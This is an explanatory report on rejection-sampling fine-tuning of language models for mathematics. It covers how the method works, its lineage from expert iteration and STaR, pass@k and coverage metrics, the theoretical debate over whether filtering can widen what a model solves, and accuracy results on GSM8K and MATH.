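# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct solutions: what it adds to a base model and what it cannot add

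## How the method works and how its effect is measured

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on solutions that a language model wrote. A developer takes problems with known answers, samples many attempts at each, discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and trains the model on the rest. The method needs few or no human-written solutions, and it runs on the same code as ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers adopted it for mathematics in 2022 and 2023, and developers still use it in 2026, usually alongside reinforcement learning.

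Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often raises scores on mathematics tests, but researchers disagree about what the model gains. If the model wrote its own training examples, it could already produce every one of them, so many argue that the method only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Others think the method can help it solve new problems, at least under some conditions.

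The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* explains that statisticians who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution sample from a simpler one and reject the draws that fail a test. Here the simpler distribution is the model's own output, and the complicated one is good output. Papers use the term "base model" loosely. In this report, it means the model before the training in question, which may be only pretrained to predict text or may already have had some fine-tuning.

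### One round, step by step

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed the method under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and LLaMA, a family of pretrained models from Meta. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on the 7,473 human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often.

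A program called the verifier then classifies each solution as correct or incorrect. In mathematics, it usually checks only whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Yuan and colleagues also used Python to recompute each calculation. For the smallest LLaMA model, which has seven billion parameters, about 53 of the 100 solutions sampled per problem passed.

Many of the 53 correct solutions per problem are near-copies of one another. To remove them, Yuan and colleagues extracted the list of equations from each solution and kept one solution per distinct list. One problem is to work out what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at 12 dollars an hour. A solution can divide 12 by 60 and multiply by 50, work out what fraction of an hour 50 minutes is and multiply that by 12, or do everything in one line. All three are kept because their equations differ. When two solutions have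 the same equations in different words, only the one whose wording differs more from the solutions already chosen is kept. This step cut the correct solutions per problem from 53 to about five, and the training set from roughly 400,000 examples to 47,000. Accuracy hardly changed, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solution paths matters more than the number of samples.

Easy problems can still crowd out hard ones, since a model solves them on nearly every attempt. To limit this, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on a weather-reporting agent, uses a cap of two and favors solutions with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter text. A cap does not help with problems where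 every sample fails, and these drop out of the training set. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems.

The last step is ordinary next-token training. For a problem x and a kept solution y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

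where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the problem and the solution so far. Lowering the loss makes the kept solution more probable. The discarded attempts do not appear in the formula at all, so the model gets no direct signal about what went wrong in them. This is one difference from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative around which much of the debate has turned. RLVR samples from the current model throughout training and usually learns from failures as well as successes. A result about RLVR is therefore not automatically a result about RFT.

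An answer check also lets through false positives, meaning solutions with the right final answer and faulty reasoning. Yuan and colleagues print three sampled solutions to a problem about a German class as examples of useful variety, but only one is sound. The class has eight students, eight more people show interest, a fourth of the newcomers drop out, and two more people leave, so twelve remain at that point. One unsound solution subtracts a fourth of all sixteen and omits the two who left, but it also gets twelve because the two mistakes cancel. The other contains several errors but still reaches the reference answer of 19. The Python check catches neither, because each individual calculation is right. Yuan and colleagues judged their filtered solutions to be of similar quality to the human ones, which seems generous given this example.

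### Whose solutions, and how many rounds

The recipe above is self-generated RFT, in which the model learns from its own samples or those of an earlier version of itself. When the samples come from a stronger model, the teacher, the training is called distillation. The best-known examples are the small models that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its R1 model. The procedure is the same from the answer check onward, but a teacher can supply correct solutions to problems that the student never solves. Evidence that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve is therefore only weak evidence that self-generated RFT does the same.

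Some experiments train a model on both its own solutions and those of stronger models. Yuan and colleagues also pooled the solutions of four LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which raised the number of distinct reasoning paths per problem from about five to nearly thirteen. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this pool produced the highest score that the paper reports for that model, but the score does not separate the effects of the two sources.

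A developer can stop after one round, as Yuan and colleagues did, or repeat the procedure by sampling from the newly trained model. The repeated version is called iterated RFT, expert iteration or self-training. Repetition matters for the dispute about reach because the second round samples from a different model. That model may produce a correct solution to a problem for which the first model produced none, and the solution then enters the training set.

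When the method is repeated, the developer can either keep training the latest model or start each round from the original model and change only the data. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems. Both performed similarly on the kind of problem used in training, but starting from the original model gave much better results on a separate coding test.

### Where the method came from

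The loop predates its use in language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", proposes moves quickly, while a tree search, the "expert", simulates thousands of games before choosing a move. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the search, making it stronger.

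In Hex, the search looks ahead, so it can find strong sequences of moves that the network alone would hardly ever choose. The language-model versions of the loop mostly kept the imitation but replaced the search with sampling the model several times and keeping whatever passes the check. The "expert" is then the same model with more tries and an answer key, and it is much less clear than in Hex that such an expert can teach the apprentice anything new.

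Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to written reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a pretrained model with six billion parameters, a few worked examples in its prompt and had it write one solution per problem. They kept the solutions with correct answers, retrained the original model on them, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. They found that the method stops improving the model once it no longer solves any new training problems, because failed problems provide no training signal. For those problems, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write a solution that leads to it.

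Several variants followed in 2023. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to match human preferences, for which there is no answer key. It samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. Every prompt therefore contributes a training example, even when all the responses are poor, whereas with an answer check a prompt contributes nothing if every response is wrong.

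Yuan and colleagues then added the selection of distinct solution paths. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used each batch of samples for several training steps in a row, raising the quality threshold each time, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this on machine translation, where quality varies by degree. A rising threshold is no use in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, so Singh and colleagues dropped it. Their version, ReST-EM, also leaves human-written solutions out of the training data and restarts training from the original model in every round. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting possible outcomes and refitting a model to them.

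The abbreviation RFT causes confusion because OpenAI also uses it for reinforcement fine-tuning, a service announced in December 2024. The service trains a customer's model by reinforcement learning against a grader, so it belongs with RLVR.

### The method's place in 2026 training pipelines

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. It has no standard implementation and can follow instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses), reinforcement learning or RLVR. Reports from 2026 support this.

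*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a vision-language model for robots, describes rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations and then train it with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each sample against the others drawn for the same problem. They then sample four solutions per query from the resulting model and keep those that reach the correct answer and whose reasoning a second language model approves. They also favour queries on which the samples agree. About a million solutions remain. Because the first reasoning model's outputs had become narrow by the end of reinforcement learning, the developers start again from the pretrained model. They train it on the solutions together with data that gives answers without reasoning, and finish with another stage of reinforcement learning.

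By the definitions above, this is closer to distillation than to self-generated RFT. The model that writes the solutions and the model that learns from them come from the same pretrained model, but the first has already been trained with reinforcement learning. A gain from this pipeline could come from the reinforcement learning, the filtering, or both.

Other developers train on filtered data before applying reinforcement learning. The *Zephyrus-R1* team trained models with RFT alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with RFT followed by reinforcement learning. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents that operate in continuous time, reports two rounds of rejection fine-tuning. Only 221 of 1,320 episodes passed the filters in the first round, and the reinforcement learning started from a model made by the same kind of filtering. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics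 and search whose developers filter supervised examples for correct responses and then apply reinforcement learning. They credit the supervised stage with establishing how the model responds, and reinforcement learning with the gains in capability. Developers commonly divide the stages' roles this way, but running the stages one after the other does not test that division.

### Benchmarks and measures

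Three benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- **GSM8K** has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems at grade-school level, each of which takes two to eight calculation steps.
- **MATH** has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With two papers a year, a typical test set has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.

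The simplest measure is accuracy under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so produces one fixed solution per problem. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both use it for their main results. It counts each problem as either solved or unsolved, so it doesn't show how close the model came to solving it.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Both are averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

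Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its samples. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, and greedy decoding will probably fail to solve it, but the same model's pass@64 is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

In practice nobody knows p. The obvious substitute is the observed success rate, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting this rate into the formula gives results that are consistently too low. The now standard estimator, which comes from the same paper, draws n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct:

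$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k samples, drawn at random without replacement from the n, are all wrong. With 200 samples of which four are correct, the estimate of pass@64 is about 79%. If the true success rate is 2%, the true pass@64 is 73%, so this estimate is too high. Other draws of 200 samples contain fewer correct solutions and give lower estimates, and the average over all draws equals the true value. The choice of n varies a good deal. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluation of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 samples for some models and 20 for others, and 20 samples are too few to estimate pass@64.

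Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples. Pass@k estimates the expected coverage for k samples. A coverage figure is meaningful only alongside the number of samples, because a model may be able to solve problems that it missed in a limited number of attempts. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 64 attempts more than half the time. Coverage also depends on sampling settings, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts.

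These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves half the problems on a test in 80% of attempts and the other half in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 41% and its pass@64 is about 86%. If training then makes the model always solve the first half and never solve the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, which a developer would report as a clear improvement, but pass@64 falls to 50%.

Pass@1 and greedy accuracy measure how often a model succeeds. Both can improve purely through sharpening, in which correct solutions that the model already produced become more frequent, so a higher score on either doesn't show that the model can solve more problems than before. Testing for that requires repeated sampling from the model before and after training, with enough samples to catch rare successes, and even then the evidence is only partial.

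## What filtering and retraining do to a model's probabilities

With unlimited samples and perfect training, a single formula would describe how one round of RFT changes the probability a model assigns to each possible solution. The argument that RFT cannot make new problems solvable starts from this formula, and the main objection is that real training departs from it.

### The target of one round

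Let π(y|x) be the probability that the base model writes the complete solution y when given problem x. It is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens. Let r(x, y) equal 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that a single sample is correct is

$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and pass@1 is the average of p(x) over problems. A developer who samples from the model and discards the failures ends up with draws from

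$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

After filtering, the solutions to a problem x follow a distribution q, which is the model's old distribution restricted to correct solutions. Each remaining probability is divided by p(x), the total probability the old model gave to correct solutions, so that the probabilities add up to one. Next-token training moves the model toward q, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data.

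Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash?* that, of all the distributions that produce only correct solutions, q is the closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is −log p(x), which is about 0.7 for a problem the model solves half the time and 6.9 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

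The verifier checks only the final answer, but filtering still changes the probabilities of individual tokens. *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, by the pseudonymous blogger hr0nix, gives a formula for this change. Let V(s) be the chance that the model finishes correctly from a partial solution s, and let Q(s, a) be that chance after it adds the token a. Filtering multiplies the probability of that token by Q(s, a)/V(s). For example, if the model finishes correctly 20% of the time from some point, but 60% of the time when its next token is "substitute", filtering makes that token three times as likely.

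### An example with two correct solutions

Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. It writes solution A with probability 0.30, writes solution B with probability 0.02, and makes an error with probability 0.68. The total probability of a correct solution, p(x), is 0.32, so exact filtering divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.32.

| | Before training | After exact filtering | After fitting 16 samples that happen to lack B |
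|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.30 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Solution B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Errors | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

Training with exact filtering removes the errors but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct solutions, so solution A, which was 15 times as likely as solution B before training, is still 15 times as likely afterward.

Developers draw a limited number of samples. With 16 samples, the chance that none is B is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. The training data then contain only A, and a model that fits them perfectly never writes B again. In the other 28% of cases, B makes up about 23% of the correct samples on average, well above its true share of 6%. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer trains on only one set of samples. If B is lost, a later round can't bring it back unless the new model still produces it.

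Yuan and colleagues drew larger samples and removed near-copies, both of which work against this. Their 100 samples per problem would include B 87% of the time. If A and B used different equations, they would then appear equally often in the training data, even though the model wrote A 15 times as often.

Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A still solves it. The loss matters if some other problem needs B's method.

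The same arithmetic gives the chance that a problem is left out of the training data entirely. With 16 samples, that chance is 72% for a problem with a 2% success rate and 98% for one with a 0.1% success rate.

### The expectation-maximisation reading

Singh and colleagues derive the same procedure from expectation-maximisation. The derivation explains why a round should not lower success on the training problems.

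The aim is to raise log p(x), the logarithm of the chance of a correct sample. Doing this directly is impractical because p(x) sums over every possible solution, so the method works with a lower bound. For any distribution q′ that contains only correct solutions,

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q' \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ and p_θ(x) is its chance of a correct sample. The expectation step chooses the q′ that makes the bound as high as possible for the current model. That choice is the filtered distribution q, and with it the two sides are equal. The maximisation step then holds q fixed and adjusts θ to bring the model closer to q, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the kept solutions. This raises the bound from a point where it equalled log p(x), so log p(x) cannot end up lower than it started.

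When one set of parameters is trained on many problems, the guarantee applies only to an average over those problems. The model can get worse on some of them as long as it improves enough on others. The guarantee also assumes unlimited samples and doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

Singh and colleagues place several other methods in this scheme. RFT, as Yuan and colleagues ran it, is one expectation step followed by one maximisation step, and RAFT alternates between the two on small batches. STaR uses greedy decoding in the expectation step, so it gets at most one solution per problem. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that STaR's answer hints, the most obvious way to get training data for problems the model never solves, led to many more false positives.

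Repeating the filtering and retraining can help because real training stops well short of q. If one round reached q exactly, every sample would already be correct, and a second round would change nothing.

### Which problems count most

How much more a model trains on easy problems than on hard ones depends on how the developer weights the correct solutions. If the developer draws 16 samples for each of two problems, one that the model solves 50% of the time and one that it solves 2% of the time, the easier problem yields eight correct solutions on average and the harder one 0.32. A developer who keeps every correct solution trains on 25 times as many examples of the easier problem, on average. If the developer instead gives each solved problem the same total weight, the harder problem gets full weight whenever at least one sample is correct, which happens 28% of the time. The easier problem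 then gets about 3.6 times as much weight on average.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that these choices amount to different objectives. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. Then

$$\nabla p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

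$$\nabla \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; r(x,y) = 1 \,\right]$$

∇ log π(y|x) is the ordinary fine-tuning update for solution y. The upper equation averages this update over all samples, counting failures as zero, so keeping every correct solution follows the gradient of p(x). The lower equation averages it over correct samples only, so weighting problems equally follows the gradient of log p(x). The lower expression is the upper one divided by p(x), so it gives hard problems more weight.

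With a limited number of samples, equal weighting follows log p(x) only approximately, because a problem with no correct sample gets no weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact result. With N samples per problem, the average update is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k(x)$$

With one sample, this is the gradient of pass@1. Each additional sample adds a term for a higher pass@k, so drawing more samples changes the training objective as well as making the updates less noisy. Equal weighting therefore optimizes for both single-sample accuracy and coverage on the training problems.

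These equations hold when samples come from the model at its current parameters, as in RLVR. RFT takes many steps on a fixed set of solutions, and because ReST-EM restarts every round, its later rounds don't begin from the parameters that produced those solutions. For RFT, the equations are therefore a guide to which problems carry weight, but they don't describe the whole course of training. Singh and colleagues cap the number of correct solutions per problem, which puts their method somewhere between the two weightings.

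Researchers have not settled how much the choice of objective matters. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) favors the logarithm because it treats questions more evenly and keeps difficult ones contributing to training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it, noting that a flexible enough model trained to the optimum would put all its probability on correct solutions under either objective. In the experiments of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, an objective close to the logarithm did better than GRPO in every setting tested and made repeated sampling up to 20 times more efficient on mathematics. This is evidence about RLVR training that stops well before the optimum.

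By discarding failures, RFT gives up a way to reduce the noise in its updates. Many RLVR algorithms use failures by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. With fresh samples, a suitable baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the updates, because ∇ log π(y|x) averages to zero over all of a model's samples, correct and incorrect. GRPO also rescales the rewards, and Davis and Recht show that it approximately follows the gradient of the arcsine of the square root of p(x). This function rises with p(x), as the logarithm does, so RFT and GRPO have closely related objectives on any one problem and differ mainly in how they weight different problems. Results about RLVR are therefore relevant to RFT, but RFT's fixed data set and limited number of samples could still make the two behave differently.

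### When training on successes makes a model worse

hr0nix set out to prove that RFT fails in environments where success can depend on chance, but found that it doesn't fail when rewards are pass-or-fail. The worry was that an agent that books flights or runs experiments may succeed by chance, and training on that success would reward whatever the agent happened to do.

Suppose an agent takes two routes equally often, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 60%, and three quarters of its successes come from the better route. An agent trained on those successes takes the better route 75% of the time, and its success rate rises to 75%. In general, if q_i is the success rate of action i, filtering changes the average success rate from E[q_i] to E[q_i²]/E[q_i]. The new value is never lower, because the variance E[q_i²] − E[q_i]² is never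 negative. hr0nix extends the proof to tasks with many steps.

The guarantee doesn't hold when rewards vary in size and the developer keeps everything above a cutoff. In one of hr0nix's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.1, while another gives +1 or −1 with equal chance, which averages zero. An agent that picks each action half the time averages 0.05. With a cutoff above 0.1, the only examples kept are those where the second action gave +1, so the trained agent always picks that action and its average reward falls to zero.

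Removing negative rewards doesn't fix this. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 100 one time in ten. An agent that chooses each equally often averages 5.5. Training on every attempt that received a reward favors the reliable action, and the average falls to 1.8. The average can also fall, though less severely, when success is worth less the longer it takes, say by a factor of γ per step. If attempts last at most T steps, the new policy's average reward is at least γ^T times the old policy's.

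Mathematics with an answer key avoids these problems. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that text generation is deterministic once the model has chosen a token, because the next state is just the old text plus that token. The reward is also either 0 or 1. But the guarantee applies to whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, so exact filtering multiplies their probability by the same factor as that of sound solutions.

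### The support argument

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. The formula for q contains π(y|x) as a factor, so q is zero wherever the base model's probability is zero. Filtering therefore can't add solutions to the support. Each later round starts from a model whose support is no larger than the base model's, so the same holds after any number of rounds. The base model could already write every solution that the final model writes and solve every problem that it solves.

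This argument is valid for an idealised model that stores a separate probability for every solution to every problem, like entries in a table. It doesn't depend on the subject matter or on the quality of the verifier. It also covers an idealised form of RLVR. Wu and colleagues show that training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor. As the penalty approaches zero, the trained model's distribution approaches q.

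Taken literally, however, the argument rules out almost nothing. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which turns any finite scores into positive probabilities, so every finite solution to every problem is already in the support. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a given 100-token solution with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which is positive but too small for anyone to ever sample that solution. Developers sometimes block the least likely tokens during sampling, which puts some solutions out of the sampler's reach, but the model still gives them positive probability.

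Wu and colleagues therefore replace support with a threshold. For a chosen small number ε, a problem is accessible to a model if the chance of a correct sample exceeds ε:

$$A_\varepsilon = \{\, x : p(x) > \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here p(x) depends on the temperature and other sampling settings, and it counts all the correct solutions to the problem together.

The support argument doesn't carry over to accessible problems, even in the idealised table. If the threshold is one in 1,000 and a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who draws 100,000 samples gets about ten correct solutions, and exact training on them would make the problem accessible. With only 100 samples, the developer has a 99% chance of getting no correct solutions. The number of samples limits RFT here, because a problem with a success rate far below 1/n rarely yields a correct solution in n attempts. Davis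 and Recht similarly note that no refinement of the update rule will help any algorithm in this family, including RLVR, if neither the model nor the developer can produce correct answers.

Accessibility is also hard to measure. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all 8,192 independent attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is below about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. The problem might still be accessible at a threshold of one in 10,000.

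### Parameters shared between problems

A real model has one set of parameters for all problems, so training on a problem that it solves changes its behavior on problems that it doesn't. For a small training step of size η on a solved problem x, the effect on another problem x′ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx \eta\; \nabla \log p(x') \cdot \nabla \log p(x)$$

Even with no solution to x′ in the training data, training makes success on x′ more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions and less likely if they point in opposing directions. The support argument does not account for this effect because it applies to each problem separately.

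The gain can be large when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 80%, the success rate rises to about 11%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but 100 samples would now include about eleven correct solutions, where before they would usually have included none. In iterated RFT, those solutions would enter the next round's training data.

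Wu and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of composition is one reason some RLVR models solve problems that their base models never solved. They also suggest, again as a hypothesis, that the base model may have had useful answers but failed to put them in the format the verifier accepts.

Shared parameters can also make solvable problems unsolvable in practice. In the idealised table, filtering never lowers the chance of success on any problem, so pass@k can't fall for any k. Yet Wu and colleagues find that coverage fell after training for several RLVR models. One possible explanation is that training on method A makes method B less likely everywhere, including on a problem that only B can solve.

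The size and direction of these effects depend on the model and the training problems. Neither the formula for q nor the support argument predicts them, so experiments are needed to determine whether RFT makes more problems accessible.

### Guarantees that assume a capable starting model

Theorists have proved that filtered training works under certain conditions. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct result. The paper describes its setting as RLVR, but its basic algorithm is a form of RFT because it samples solutions from a fixed starting model, keeps the correct ones and fits a model to them.

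The central assumption, a coverage condition, is that for every problem the starting model writes one particular correct solution, the one a perfect model would write, with probability at least 1/C. This differs from coverage in the sense of problems solved within a given number of samples. The algorithm draws somewhat more than C samples per problem, then removes duplicates, wrong answers and any solution whose probability is below 1/C. It chooses a model whose output is among the remaining solutions on as many training problems as possible. With enough training problems, this model answers at least a share 1 − ε of new problems correctly, where ε is the error rate the developer tolerates. The number of training problems needed grows roughly as d/ε, where d measures how varied the candidate models are.

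The proof also requires each candidate model to be deterministic, with one fixed output per problem, and one of them to be perfect. Each problem must have a single correct answer, and the verifier must never make a mistake.

The coverage condition is also hard to meet because it concerns one exact sequence of tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% writes a particular 1,000-token solution only about four times in 100,000, even if it reaches the right answer with some solution on most attempts. The number of samples the algorithm draws per problem grows with C, and is about 20,500 for C = 1,000, 10,000 problems and a 5% chance of failure.

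This is a theorem about sharpening. The success rate can rise from one in 1,000 to nearly 100%, but only if the starting model already solves every problem at least occasionally. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a version in which a small share of problems falls outside this condition, and they say they give up on solving those.

Their main result is that sharpening needs fewer sampled solutions with a curriculum, in which the current model's mistakes determine what it trains on next. The algorithm trains a series of models instead of a single one. Each model concentrates on problems that the earlier ones tend to get wrong, and the models then vote on the answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of sampled solutions falls from dC/ε to dC + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and a target error ε of 1%, that is a drop from 100,000d to 1,100d. However, the curriculum doesn't extend sharpening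 to new problems.

The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does prove an extension to new problems. It studies tasks in which a fixed but unknown rule updates a state step by step, such as keeping a running total modulo some number. The starting model can handle short blocks of steps but almost never a full-length problem. If it gets each block right half the time, it solves a 20-block problem about once in a million attempts, so training directly on the long problems would produce almost no correct solutions.

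The algorithm cuts the long problems into blocks, applies standard RLVR fine-tuning to the blocks, and chains the results. Errors add up along the chain, so the block model has to be very accurate. With 20 blocks, an error rate of 1.25% per block keeps the total below 25%. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by training several models on each other's mistakes, as in the first paper. The resources it needs depend on how well the starting model does on short blocks, rather than on its tiny chance of solving a whole problem. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion.

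The result shows that training on a model's own verified outputs can make an inaccessible problem accessible. But it relies on conditions that RFT for mathematics usually lacks. The same deterministic rule must apply at every step, and the current state must contain everything that matters for the next one, so that any part of a long problem is a valid short problem. The verifier must also be able to check a guess about the state at any intermediate point, which an answer key for a competition problem doesn't allow.

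## Accuracy gains from training on a model's own correct solutions

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions raised its single-attempt accuracy by about six points in the best-known experiments of 2023. On newer open models, the change in single-attempt accuracy ranges from a loss of five points to a gain of 23.

### LLaMA on grade-school problems

Yuan and colleagues compared LLaMA models trained only on the human-written GSM8K solutions with models also trained on their own correct solutions, filtered from 100 samples per problem. The extra solutions raised test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Sampling took about 10 GPU-hours for the smaller model, compared with 82,000 for its pretraining.

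The scores themselves are now out of date. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a starting accuracy of 92.5% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The size of the gain and the conditions under which it appeared still matter.

The model that wrote the solutions had already been trained on human ones. With eight worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.0%. Training on human solutions added about 25 points, and training on the model's own solutions added about six more. The experiment therefore measures how much self-generated solutions add to human ones, but it doesn't show that they can replace them.

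The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, scoring 54.6% without training on its own solutions and 54.5% with it. Almost 89 of every 100 samples were correct, but they contained on average only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, compared with more than five for the smaller models. Yuan and colleagues think the model had memorized the human solutions. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 raised the number of distinct solutions per problem to 4.77.

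The same model did improve, to 57.9%, when Yuan and colleagues trained it on solutions pooled from five LLaMA models, four of them smaller than it. Evidently it could still learn from model-written solutions, but its own were too similar to one another. Training on the pooled solutions of the four smaller models also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%, although some of those solutions came from models stronger than it. A 65-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the four-model pool.

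### Why distinct solutions matter more than their number

Removing near-copies of solutions barely changed Yuan and colleagues' results, and slightly improved them for three of the four models. This is probably because a near-copy only trains the model to repeat something it already writes often. A solution with different equations shows the model another way to reach the answer, which a different problem may require.

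The trained models' output supports the same conclusion. For many test problems, models trained on the pooled solutions found more than ten different calculations that reached the right answer, while models trained only on human solutions could barely produce more than eight. This comparison is less well controlled because the pooled set was also larger.

Sampling is an inefficient way to find distinct solutions because the common ones turn up early and later samples mostly repeat them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, three samples per problem gave 1.44 distinct solutions on average, 12 gave 2.20, 50 gave 3.94 and 100 gave 5.25. Doubling the samples from 50 to 100 therefore added only a third more distinct solutions. Accuracy also rose more slowly as the number of samples grew. Three samples per problem raised it by about two points, a third of the gain from 100.

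Even a new solution adds less than a new problem would, because the model has already seen the question. A grade-school problem also has a limited number of sensible solutions. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) found, in experiments with DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 2 7B, that self-generated RFT helped about as much as doubling the synthetic training set. Learning from wrong steps as well helped as much as making the set eight times larger.

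### Several rounds on PaLM 2

Singh and colleagues tested iterated RFT on PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They started from pretrained models, and the only human solutions in their procedure were a few worked examples in the prompt. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 points for the smaller model and 6.34 points for the larger one, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that stronger models gain less. MATH's greater difficulty may explain the different result, since a strong model still fails many competition problems and so has more left to learn.

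They also trained two models on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which they had a correct model-written solution, one using a single human solution to each problem and the other a single model-written solution. Training on the model-written solutions gave higher accuracy, and using more of them per problem and more rounds raised it further.

The number of solutions can't explain that result, because both models were trained on the same number of solutions to the same problems. Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so training on them changes it less. *Know When You're Wrong* supports this with a much stronger model. Training Qwen3-4B on the human GSM8K solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.09%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.62%. Most of the gap between the two trained versions is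 accuracy lost by training on the human solutions, and only about two points are improvement over the starting model.

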